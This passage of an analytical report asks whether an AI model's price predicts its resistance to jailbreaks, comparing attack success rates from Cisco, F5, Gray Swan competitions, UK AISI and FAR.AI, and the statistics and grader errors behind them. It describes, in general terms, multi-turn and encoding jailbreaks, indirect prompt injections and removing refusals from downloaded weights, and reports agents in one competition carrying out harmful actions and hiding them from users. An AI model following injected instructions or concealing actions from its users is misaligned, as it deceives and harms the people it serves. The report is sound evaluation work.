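When a study tests only open-weight models, access can't explain any differences between them. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight such models from eight developers. Each model received 1,024 single-turn prompts. In the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. These attacks covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies.

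The table also lists the number of parameters each model uses to process a token, taken from the developers' specifications. Some models use all their parameters for every token, while others use only a small share.

| Model | Developer | Parameters used per token (billions) | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 1 | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 3.6 | 6.35% | 39.66% |
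| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 12 | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 37 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 33 | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 123 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

Multi-turn attack success rates varied by 67 points among open-weight models, so open weights alone do not determine how a model responds to jailbreaks.

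Differences of a few points in the table are less meaningful. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations. If that is the total across all the models, each model had about 62, and its ASR has a margin of error of up to 12 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted and graded the conversations, and an outdated model may misjudge some answers. The researchers reached some models through online services and ran others themselves, so a host's filter could have affected some results. None of these problems is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemma and Mistral Large 2.

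Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to the developers' priorities. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in their technical reports, and their models had an ASR of 80% or more. Google and OpenAI described precautions against malicious modification, and their models had the lowest ASRs. Meta also described precautions, but its model had an ASR of 87%. Meta told customers that they were responsible for tailoring safety to their own use, which may explain the exception.

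The study also allows a rough test of price within the open-weight group, because models that use more parameters per token need more computing power and so cost more to run. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between parameters used per token and multi-turn robustness is −0.98. The models that were cheapest to run by this measure were the most robust, which is the opposite of what the claim about price implies.

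This correlation is significant even with eight models, but the result is less firm than that suggests. Parameters per token are only a stand-in for price, and Li and colleagues found that models with similar counts could have different list prices. Ranking by total parameters weakens the correlation to −0.62, short of the magnitude of 0.74 needed for significance. The single-turn results give about −0.7.

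A model as small as one billion parameters may also look robust only because it loses track of a long conversation or writes answers too poor for the grader to count as harmful. Each model also comes from a different developer, so a few companies' safety decisions could produce the whole pattern. The result is poor evidence that cheap models are safer, but it does suggest that an open model can be cheap to run without being easy to jailbreak in conversation.

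Cisco's two studies allow a comparison of open and closed models from the same company, because both include models from Google and OpenAI. Google's small open model had a multi-turn ASR of 26%, while its closed flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had 73%. OpenAI's open model had 40%, compared with 12% to 25% for its closed ones.

The open-weight study counted whole conversations instead of individual attacks, which usually gives a higher attack success rate. This could explain some of the difference between OpenAI's models, but it would only have made Google's open model look worse. Google's cheap open model still resisted these attacks better than its expensive closed one.

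### The same weights from different hosts

The cleanest way to study the effect of price would be to attack the same open-weight model on several hosts that charge different prices, because the model's developer, training and age would all be the same. If the attack success rate were higher on the cheaper hosts, customers who chose them would be giving up protection to save money.

Hosts sell noticeably different versions of the same model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, measured six open models on competing hosts in three rounds. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict answer quality. One host's version performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning.

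The study measured quality, not safety. A poorly running model might refuse less often, or it might give answers too confused to help an attacker. Li and colleagues, who also did not test safety, note that hosts may compress a model, train it further, rewrite prompts or add safety layers without changing the model's name.

Evidence on jailbreaks comes mainly from small projects. *Research Disclaimer*, a page from an independent security project, compares two ways of using a 405-billion-parameter model hosted by Together AI. No attacks succeeded on the shared service, but 26.6% succeeded on a copy reserved for one customer. The project attributes the difference to a filter on the shared service and gives the same explanation for success rates of zero on five models.

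This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate on the shared service had been 26.6%, there would have been a less than 5% chance of seeing no successes in even ten attempts. The cause is much less certain, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, such as how far the host had compressed the model. The comparison also covers only one model on one host, and the project checks its findings with a proprietary process that outsiders cannot repeat.

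In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 refused more unsafe requests on Moonshot's own service than on an unfiltered one, which also suggests that a service can change a model's score. The audit was also small, and its refusal test used no jailbreaks. SecureBio's repeated tests are stronger evidence of this effect, although they tested closed models and measured changes over time.

Neither comparison of hosts shows whether paying more buys protection against jailbreaks. Shared services usually charge by the token, while customers with reserved copies rent hardware by the hour, so which costs less depends on how heavily the customer uses the model. Most hosts also charge about the same for popular models, so there is little price difference to explain a difference in robustness. If two hosts both charge the developer's price and only one has a filter, customers can't tell from the price which one has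 it.

No published jailbreak test appears to compare the free and paid versions of a service either. Tech Against Terrorism plans to add that comparison to a later version of its benchmark.

A convincing test of hosts would usually need only about 290 harmful requests per host to distinguish an ASR of 20% from one of 30%. The tester would need to send the same requests to every host at about the same time and record whether the service or the model refused. The tester would also need to run an unfiltered copy of the model on their own servers to see what each host had added.

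### Safeguards that users can remove

The ASRs above all measure attacks made through prompts, but users can also remove the refusals from a downloaded model, as CAISI warned. One of the two altered models in the terrorism pilot complied with every request.

An open-weight model's measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on how well it resists misuse. The difference between a 5% and a 95% ASR may matter little to someone who can alter the weights. It matters more to a company that hosts the model for customers, who can send prompts but cannot change the weights. GLM-5.2's refusals under public jailbreaks are an advantage for such a company, though they would not stop a skilled attacker with a private copy.

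List price matters little for open models, because attackers can remove refusals from expensive ones as well as cheap ones. The largest models need servers that few individuals own, which deters some attackers but does not stop an organisation with enough money or a host willing to sell access to an altered version.

A safeguard that limits a model's knowledge, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, is harder to undo than a refusal. But a determined user could still try to train the missing ability back in, so a developer needs to know how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it maliciously.

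For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high biological risk. The result was reassuring because the model's ability was limited, not because its refusals had survived the training. That reassurance may not last, because open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

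## Model age, capability and developer as explanations

Whether a model is open or closed leaves much of the variation in robustness unexplained, because robustness varies widely within each group. A model's age, capability and developer are all related to its price, so any of them could produce a correlation between price and robustness.

### Model age

A model's age can create or hide a link between price and robustness. A cheap model may be an old one that its developer has discounted or a new, small one, and an old model can also stay expensive. In April 2026, F5 Labs' agent leaderboard implied a price of $12.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and $1.45 for the new GPT-5.4 Nano. The newer model scored higher on F5's measures of capability (24.4% against 17.3%) and resistance to attacks by AI agents (87.22 against 79.48). Pairs like this make cheap models look more robust,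 while discounted old models with weak safeguards would have the opposite effect.

Open-weight models are especially likely to become less robust with age. Attackers keep publishing new jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that a developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts.

Newer versions are not reliably more robust. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about seven points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on F5's security index, CASI, and GPT-4.1 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 then scored much higher than the models before them. OpenAI's score fell about four points with GPT-5.1 and rose 11 with GPT-5.2.

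The scores of xAI's models changed the most:

| Model | Date of test | CASI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Before April 2026 | 17.94 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 3.32 |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 76.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 89.61 |
| Grok 4.20 | May 2026 | 68.64 |
| Grok 4.3 | July 2026 | 16.25 |
| Grok 4.3 | August 2026 | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 45.20 |

Grok 4.20 scored almost 72 points higher than Grok 3. F5 Labs said it was unclear whether the improvement was permanent or came from a rewritten system prompt, the instructions that a developer or host places before every conversation. F5 (2026) reported that Grok 4.20 had lost 21 points by May, and in July the newer Grok 4.3 scored lower than Grok 3.

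Grok 4 gained 73 points in two months, which the month-to-month changes in F5's attacks can hardly explain. Four other models appear in both the August and October 2025 tables, and none of their scores changed by more than 1.5 points. One of them is Microsoft's Phi-4, an open-weight model whose parameters stayed the same, so its steady score suggests that the test had not become easier. F5 Labs listed the October version of Grok 4 as Grok-4-0709, which appears to refer to the original July release. If so, xAI had probably changed something other than the model itself, such as a filter or the system prompt.

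OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini rose about 30 points between February and April 2026, from the low-to-mid 50s to the mid-to-high 80s. This was mostly a recovery, since GPT-5 had scored 82 in January and GPT-5 mini 86. February's attacks were probably not much harder overall, because the open-weight MiniMax M2 stayed within 6.5 points from February to May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed within two. F5 says that some developers update a model without changing its name, and mentions the original GPT-5 when making this point. A new filter or system prompt could also have caused the fall and recovery, but price did not, since F5's tables imply that GPT-5 cost $11.25 in both January and February.

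Other changes are harder to attribute to the developer. The open-weight MiniMax M2.5 lost 29 points between April and May 2026, probably because, as with Qwen3.5-397B, the host changed its service or F5 changed its attacks.

The change to the safeguards is public for Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended access to the model after Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to make it identify known software flaws. According to F5 Labs, Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, a program that flags suspect requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests. Jailbreak tests from early June and July would therefore have measured different safeguards under the same model name.

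The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required them to develop a new attack. The institute credits new safety training, better monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

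This is the clearest evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it comes from only two systems. The institute does not name them or say whether they came from the same developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) said that its experts needed about 30 minutes to break one developer's latest model and about five hours to break another's. If the two systems in the fortyfold comparison came from different developers, a gap like this could explain much of the difference. Davies also called attack time a rough measure, and it depends on the experts' skill, which improves with practice.

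### Capability

Expensive models are usually more capable. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quoted in October 2026, said that bigger models generally perform better and cost more per token. If more capable models also resisted jailbreaks better, capability could explain why expensive models tend to be more robust.

F5's August table allows a rough check because it gives a capability score for each of its ten models. Rank correlations calculated from the table for this report are 0.66 between price and capability but only 0.26 between capability and robustness. The correlation between price and robustness is 0.61, and it stays at 0.61 in a partial correlation, which removes the effect of capability on both. Capability therefore explains almost none of the correlation between price and robustness in this table, although ten models selected for their high scores are too few to settle the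 question.

Greater capability could make a model either more or less robust to jailbreaks. A more capable model may be better at recognising an attack, and Cisco's single-turn results are weak evidence of this. But it may also understand an attack that would confuse a weaker model, such as a request written in code. The UK AI Security Institute adds that an attacker may be able to talk to a capable model in a language or encoding that a less capable monitoring model cannot read.

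#### Competitions between attackers and agents

The largest studies of capability and robustness come from public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Many of these attacks are indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in data the agent reads, as in CAISI's hijacking tests. They test whether a model will follow a third party's instructions instead of its user's, whereas jailbreak tests measure whether it will help a malicious user. The competitions are therefore only indirect evidence of jailbreak robustness, since a model could refuse every request about weapons and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

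*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules, in 44 simulated workplaces and other settings. The agents ran on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke some rules. Attacks through chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time.

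The researchers compared the models' vulnerability to the attacks with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but the researchers found "minimal to no consistent correlation" when they looked at individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, yet it was not proportionately more robust.

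The UK AI Security Institute reported an R² of 0.097 between capability and robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. This means that a straight line based on capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

A second competition gave almost the same result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 models using only indirect injections. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. The correlation between GPQA scores and ASR was −0.31 (p = 0.3). If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten.

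The two correlations are weak, but they have the same size and direction, so it is plausible that greater capability makes models slightly more robust. They are not fully independent, because both competitions included models from many of the same companies, and neither is evidence that capability is the main influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

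Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the larger and more expensive models were more robust, with an ASR of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Only Haiku had reasoning switched on, so the comparison is slightly uneven. The 0.8-point gap between Haiku and Opus is also small compared with the eight points between Opus and Gemini. Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite was more robust than Nova 1 Premier, the top model in its previous range, so a light model can be more robust than an older premium one.

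#### Studies of model size

Comparing commercial models cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) instead compared models of different sizes within two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The largest models had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers trained most of the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and used automated attacks to make them change correct answers.

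Among models without safety training, larger ones were not consistently more robust. When classifying film reviews, the smallest Pythia model failed under almost every attack, while the largest failed less than 20% of the time. In the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. In a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference.

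The results were different for Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues tested these on StrongREJECT, the set of harmful prompts that Agarwal used in the August audit. Larger models were more robust at every step. Before any attack, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, refused about 56% of the requests, compared with 98% for the model with 14 billion. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from safety training.

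Their experiments with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that succeeded against it, support this explanation. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but each example took more computing power to process, and they needed more computing power overall than smaller models to reach the same robustness. A developer that makes the effort can therefore protect a small model with relatively little computing power. The experiments mostly used classification tasks, though, and even the largest models were small by commercial standards, so the result may not hold for protecting a flagship model against jailbreaks.

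*Phare LLM benchmark V2*, published in December 2025 by Giskard, a company that tests AI models, also reports no meaningful correlation between model size and jailbreak resistance. Less capable models did better against encoding attacks, which put the request in a code or an unusual format. Giskard attributes this to their difficulty in decoding the request, so the protection would disappear as small models became more capable.

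Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, a later page covering more than 50 models, describes larger models as "generally safer", again except against encoding attacks. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, which concerned only jailbreaks, because the later statement covers several kinds of safety, including bias and false information.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models are useful to compare because they share a developer and a generation. In each of F5 Labs' monthly tables from September 2025 to January 2026, GPT-5 Nano scored highest of the three, followed by GPT-5 mini and then GPT-5, which cost 25 times as much as Nano. F5 Labs gave the same explanation as Giskard, that smaller models often fail to follow complex attacks. The pattern did not hold in the next family where it could be checked, as GPT-5.4 scored higher than both of its smaller versions in April and May 2026.

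Reasoning also makes a model more capable, but its effect on robustness is inconsistent. In October 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored ten points higher with reasoning than without it, and Cisco later found a large benefit for Grok 4.1 Fast. But F5's *CASI Leaderboard Shifts, Developer Role Attack, and Three Concerning Incidents* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored lower in April, by up to 30 points within a family. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

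### The developer

Differences in jailbreak resistance are larger and more consistent between companies than between model sizes. In Giskard's December 2025 results, every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half. Google DeepMind helped fund the benchmark, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias towards a sponsor. In F5's July 2026 results, the latest flagship models had capability scores from roughly 38% to 53%, but their CASI scores ranged from 16 to 93.

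Davies argues that companies' targeted investment explains these differences better than capability does. When Davies began this work, some people expected models to become hard to jailbreak once they were clever enough to understand what an attacker wanted. In the competition data, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. Davies attributes the much larger, fortyfold increase in attack time to deliberate work such as extra classifiers and training against attacks.

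The best support for this argument comes from tests of a single model. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. As with the uneven protection that FAR.AI found, the model's price, capability, age and developer cannot explain this thirtyfold difference, because they were the same for both kinds of request. The company had concentrated its safeguards on biology. The institute and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave agree that some kinds of misuse are also easier to separate from legitimate use, which could account for part of the difference even if the company spent the same amount on each.

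The institute works with many of the leading developers, so it has inside knowledge of some of their safeguards. But neither its report nor the talk gives figures for how much any company spent. "Investment" is therefore partly inferred from the results, and a company could have spent heavily on methods that did not work.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already had working defences against it. Technical solutions therefore existed, but the companies with weaker defences may have been unable to afford them or may have had other priorities.

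#### How much of the variation the developer explains

*Safety Training Return on Investment*, by the small research project Failure First, attributes an estimated 65.3% of the variation in ASR to the developer and 1.1% to the number of parameters. In another analysis, Failure First attributes an estimated 29.5% to the developer and about 2% to model size.

A share of this kind, known as eta-squared (η²), compares the differences between developers with the differences between all models. Suppose one developer's two models have ASRs of 10% and 20%, and another's have 50% and 60%. The four ASRs average 35%, and their squared distances from that average are 625, 225, 225 and 625, which sum to 1,700. Replacing each model's ASR with its developer's average, 15% or 55%, puts all four models 20 points from the overall average, so the squared distances sum to 1,600. The developer's share is 1,600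 ÷ 1,700, or 94%.

The share describes how the results are grouped and does not identify a cause. If one company charges more, releases newer models and trains them better, all of that counts towards its share.

The share is also high by chance when there are few models per developer. If every developer had only one model, each model's ASR would equal its developer's average and the share would be 100%, even if developers had no influence. The analysis that produced 65.3% covered 21 models from 12 developers. Assigning those models to developers at random would give an average share of (12 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 55%. The published figure is only ten points higher, and random assignment would match or exceed it roughly one time in four. These are original calculations. Failure First's claim that the developer matters 57.5 times as much as size is misleading, because by chance alone the developer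 would account for 55% and size for only about 5%.

The two figures differ partly because Failure First counted only full compliance as success in the 65.3% analysis, but also counted partial compliance in the 29.5% analysis, which covered 15 developers. The number of models per developer may also have differed, which would change the share expected by chance. Failure First reports a p-value of 0.29 for the lower figure, so the two results are about equally weak evidence that the developer matters.

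Failure First also gave different developers' models different sets of prompts, so a company whose models received harder prompts would look worse. One of the 12 "providers" in the 65.3% analysis is Ollama, which is software for running other companies' models. The other analysis lists Meta and Meta-Llama separately, although they are the same company. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, so the eight-billion-parameter figure that Failure First appears to use must be an estimate.

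In Failure First's data on individual prompts, models from the same developer were more likely to fail on the same prompts than models from different developers (average correlation 0.26 versus 0.12). Models from the same developer also shared weaknesses in the 2025 competition. This is probably because developers reuse training data and methods across their models.

### Whether price competition affects safety spending

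In F5's August table, the correlation between price and robustness almost disappeared without Anthropic's models. Price may still matter, because removing a developer, or comparing models only within each company, assumes that the developer is a confounder. If price competition leads some developers to spend less on safeguards, these methods would remove a real effect of price.

Suppose developer L sells three models for $1 to $3, each with an ASR of about 60%, and developer H sells three for $10 to $30, each with an ASR of about 20%. Within each company, ASR does not vary with price. L may have weak safeguards because its low prices leave no money for better ones. If so, less competition could make its models safer. Or L may simply care less about misuse and happen to have low costs, in which case higher prices would change nothing. The prices and ASRs would be the same in both cases, so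 statistically adjusting those numbers could not show which explanation is right.

The competition explanation is plausible because filters add to the cost of every query, so a company trying to undercut its rivals has a reason to leave them out. It also fits OpenAI's change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which scored 11 points higher in F5 Labs' January 2026 table and had an implied price of $15.75, up from $11.25. F5 Labs credited "significant security investment". However, the price may have risen for reasons unrelated to safety, and F5 Labs gave no figures for the investment.

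Several results are difficult to explain by competition. Grok 4 cost $18 when F5 Labs tested it in October 2025, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4, but scored 18 points lower. Gemini 3 Pro, which cost $14, was one of the weakest models in Cisco's test. Neither company was charging low prices that could have forced it to neglect safeguards. Much of the cost of safety work is also fixed, since a company has to develop a training method or classifier only once. A developer that sells many cheap tokens may therefore afford more of this work than one that sells a few expensive ones.

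Comparisons within a company can still provide some evidence. Small, cheap models usually have more competitors than flagships, so if competition weakened safeguards, a company's cheap models should be less robust than its expensive ones. The opposite was true of the GPT-5 family for five months, and in Cisco's test OpenAI's cheapest models were also its most robust. But a company may use the same safety training for its whole range. Price pressure on one model could then weaken safeguards in all of them, and comparing models within the company would not reveal the effect.

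To tell whether competition or companies' priorities are responsible, researchers would need to know what each developer spent on safeguards for each release, including staff, computing power for safety training and the cost of running filters. They would also need profit margins, because a low price does not mean a low margin if the model is cheap to run. Safety spending should fall when margins do if competition is responsible, but stay much the same if companies' priorities are.

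Price cuts could also serve as natural experiments. Researchers could run the same attacks on the version of DeepSeek V4 Pro available when its price was cut in May and on the upgraded August version. The results would show whether the safeguards had changed, but many other things could have changed between the two versions.

A better test would start with an event that pressures only some developers to cut prices, such as the release of a cheap rival to one kind of model. Researchers could run the same attacks on models released before and after the event, then compare developers that had to cut prices with those that did not. If safeguards weakened only at the developers that cut prices, competition would be the likely cause, and controlling for the developer would have hidden part of price's effect.

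## How the choice of evaluator changes the answer

Two evaluators can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because each chooses its own requests, attacks and graders. Agarwal, for example, ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most robust of four models a few months after FAR.AI had bypassed the model's safeguards almost every time. Differences in testing could therefore create or hide a link between price and robustness, even if every evaluator is honest and careful.

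### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Whether the two conditions hold depends on the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the grader.

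The test requests have to be ones that a model should refuse. Otherwise, a model that answers them will have a high ASR without being dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks and found many that were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's rules, seven borderline and two acceptable.

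Results from two evaluations are comparable only if their attacks represent the same kind of attacker. Someone who adjusts a prompt until it works on the target model is a greater threat than someone who reuses a prompt developed on another model. FAR.AI's leaderboard left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, while Cisco's multi-turn test relied on them, so the two tests measured resistance to different threats.

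### The effect of repeated tries

If each jailbreak attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that 30 attempts all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so at least one succeeds about 96% of the time. A table that mixed single-attempt and best-of-30 figures would therefore make some models look far less robust than others only because they were tested with more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreaks. The original researchers reported attack success rates of 89% and 31% against the same Llama 2 model and concluded that the first jailbreak was more effective. But they had collected 392 responses per request for the first jailbreak and only one for the second.

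Repeating a request can work about as well as using the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, without a jailbreak, using a setting that made its answers more random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the same model had an ASR of 31% with a single try and 88% under the best jailbreak, though that study used a different grader.

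Readers cannot convert a single-try figure into a best-of-30 figure without more data. Suppose one model always answers the same 10% of requests and always refuses the rest, while another has a 10% chance of answering any request on each try. Both have an ASR of 10% with one try. With 30 tries, the first model's ASR is still 10%, while the second's is 96%.

Real models fall between these extremes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report*, a study led by Fudan University in Shanghai, tried 30 jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests. A grader judged 54% of GPT-5.2's responses safe, but the model resisted all 30 jailbreaks on only 6% of the requests. If the jailbreaks had succeeded independently, it would have resisted all 30 on practically none. (The two figures also came from different graders.)

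The number of tries also affects how well a test separates models. GPT-5.2 gave a much larger share of safe responses than ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, which scored 31%. But all five models resisted every jailbreak on only 0% to 6% of requests, and most of these scores were too close to rank. A link between price and robustness could therefore appear in the first measure but not the second.

### How often graders are wrong

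A grader can miss harmful responses or flag safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors affect an ASR. If a share α of responses is harmful, and the grader flags a share T of the harmful responses and a share F of the safe ones, the expected ASR is Tα + F(1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful responses half the time. For the first model, the grader flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the safe ones, so the measured ASR is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The second model looks less robust, even though the grader is right 80% of the time on both.

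Changing the grader can change whether a cheaper model appears more or less robust than an expensive one. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that attacked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haiku appeared more robust under a rule-based grader, which gave attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet. It appeared less robust under a grader based on ChatGPT, which gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

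#### Comparisons with human judgement

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common graders on responses that people had already labelled. One set contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. People had labelled only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks, so a grader that counted every non-refusal as a success would be wrong about the other 78%.

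The most accurate grader, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched people's on 95% of the 330 responses. The grader from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, gives a single overall verdict and matched on 85.5%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader flagged about 85 responses as jailbreaks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real ones. The false flags and misses partly cancelled out, so it would have given an ASR of 26%, fairly close to the 22% that people found, but they may not cancel out for another model.

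*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, is much more pessimistic. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and used one grader to pick out responses that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these and judged only about 22% harmful. (Judging by its counts, the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The researchers then tested four other graders on a balanced sample of the labelled responses, and these graders did little better than chance.

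This result makes graders look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that the first grader had called safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. The audit is more persuasive about repeated tries, since each extra response is another safe answer that could be wrongly flagged as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many tries had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

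#### The errors in FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers, a rate that is low for a single try but adds up over many. If an attacker tried each request 30 times on a model that never gave a harmful answer, and the graders' errors were independent, the graders would flag at least one answer for about half of the requests (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids this problem because a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 75% of the requests, and occasional false alarms cannot produce that result.

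Missed jailbreaks are a bigger problem for the leaderboard. The graders missed 23.6% of harmful answers, so by the formula above, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to record a 75% success rate. This assumes errors are spread evenly across requests, but it suggests the real threshold was much higher than the stated one.

The graders missed 24.7% of harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from Grok 4.3, so their errors cannot explain a large gap between Google's models and xAI's. Timm and colleagues checked 200 answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by hand and, in the final count, found no successful jailbreaks, so the graders' miss rate for those models is unknown. They also rechecked only the answers on which people and the graders had disagreed, so the recheck could not have lowered the agreement rate, which rose from 86% to 89%.

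#### Answers that comply but do not help

Graders also differ in how much detail they require. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people counted an answer as harmful if it gave some relevant information with warnings, even if the information was wrong. FAR.AI's labellers required specific methods, quantities or steps, but did not check whether these were correct.

The level of detail an evaluator requires in a successful jailbreak could affect cheap models' scores more than expensive models' scores. A small model may comply with a request for help with a weapon but give an answer too vague to use. Only a lenient evaluator would count that answer as a successful jailbreak, so a lenient test could show cheap models to be less robust than expensive ones when a strict test of the same models would not.

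### How much a small test can show

Even a perfect grader cannot make up for a small sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect that fall only 19% of the time. Most published jailbreak tests are therefore too small to rank the most robust models.

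A result of zero sets only an upper limit on the true success rate of attacks. By the 3/*N* rule that FAR.AI used, no successes in 520 independent attempts means the rate is probably below 0.6%. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 hijacking attacks in CAISI's test, but with so few attacks the true rate could still be almost 10%.

These limits assume that the results are independent. When results come in related groups, Kaur divides their number by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the average group size and *r* is the correlation within groups. If a benchmark contains ten variations of every prompt and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so its results are equivalent to little more than half as many independent ones.

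The same correction shows why 15 models from five developers carry less information than 15 independent models. Models from one company usually share training data, safety methods and filters, so testing a second one partly repeats the first test. In Cisco's multi-turn test of closed models, each developer had three models on average, and the ASRs give a within-company correlation of about 0.78. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.78 = 2.56, so the 15 results are worth about six independent ones. (This is an original calculation, and five companies are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.)

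Strictly speaking, this correction applies only to an average attack success rate. The correlation between price and robustness loses less information because prices also vary within companies. Still, the significance threshold of 0.52 was too lenient because it treats all 15 models as independent. With six independent models, the threshold would be 0.89. Cisco's multi-turn correlation of 0.42 is below both thresholds.

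If an expert runs an adaptive attack of a hundred prompts, basing each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different attacker or a fresh search.

### Evaluators' interests

#### The US government

The way officials presented the US government's tests invites suspicion. NIST's September 2025 release on DeepSeek quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

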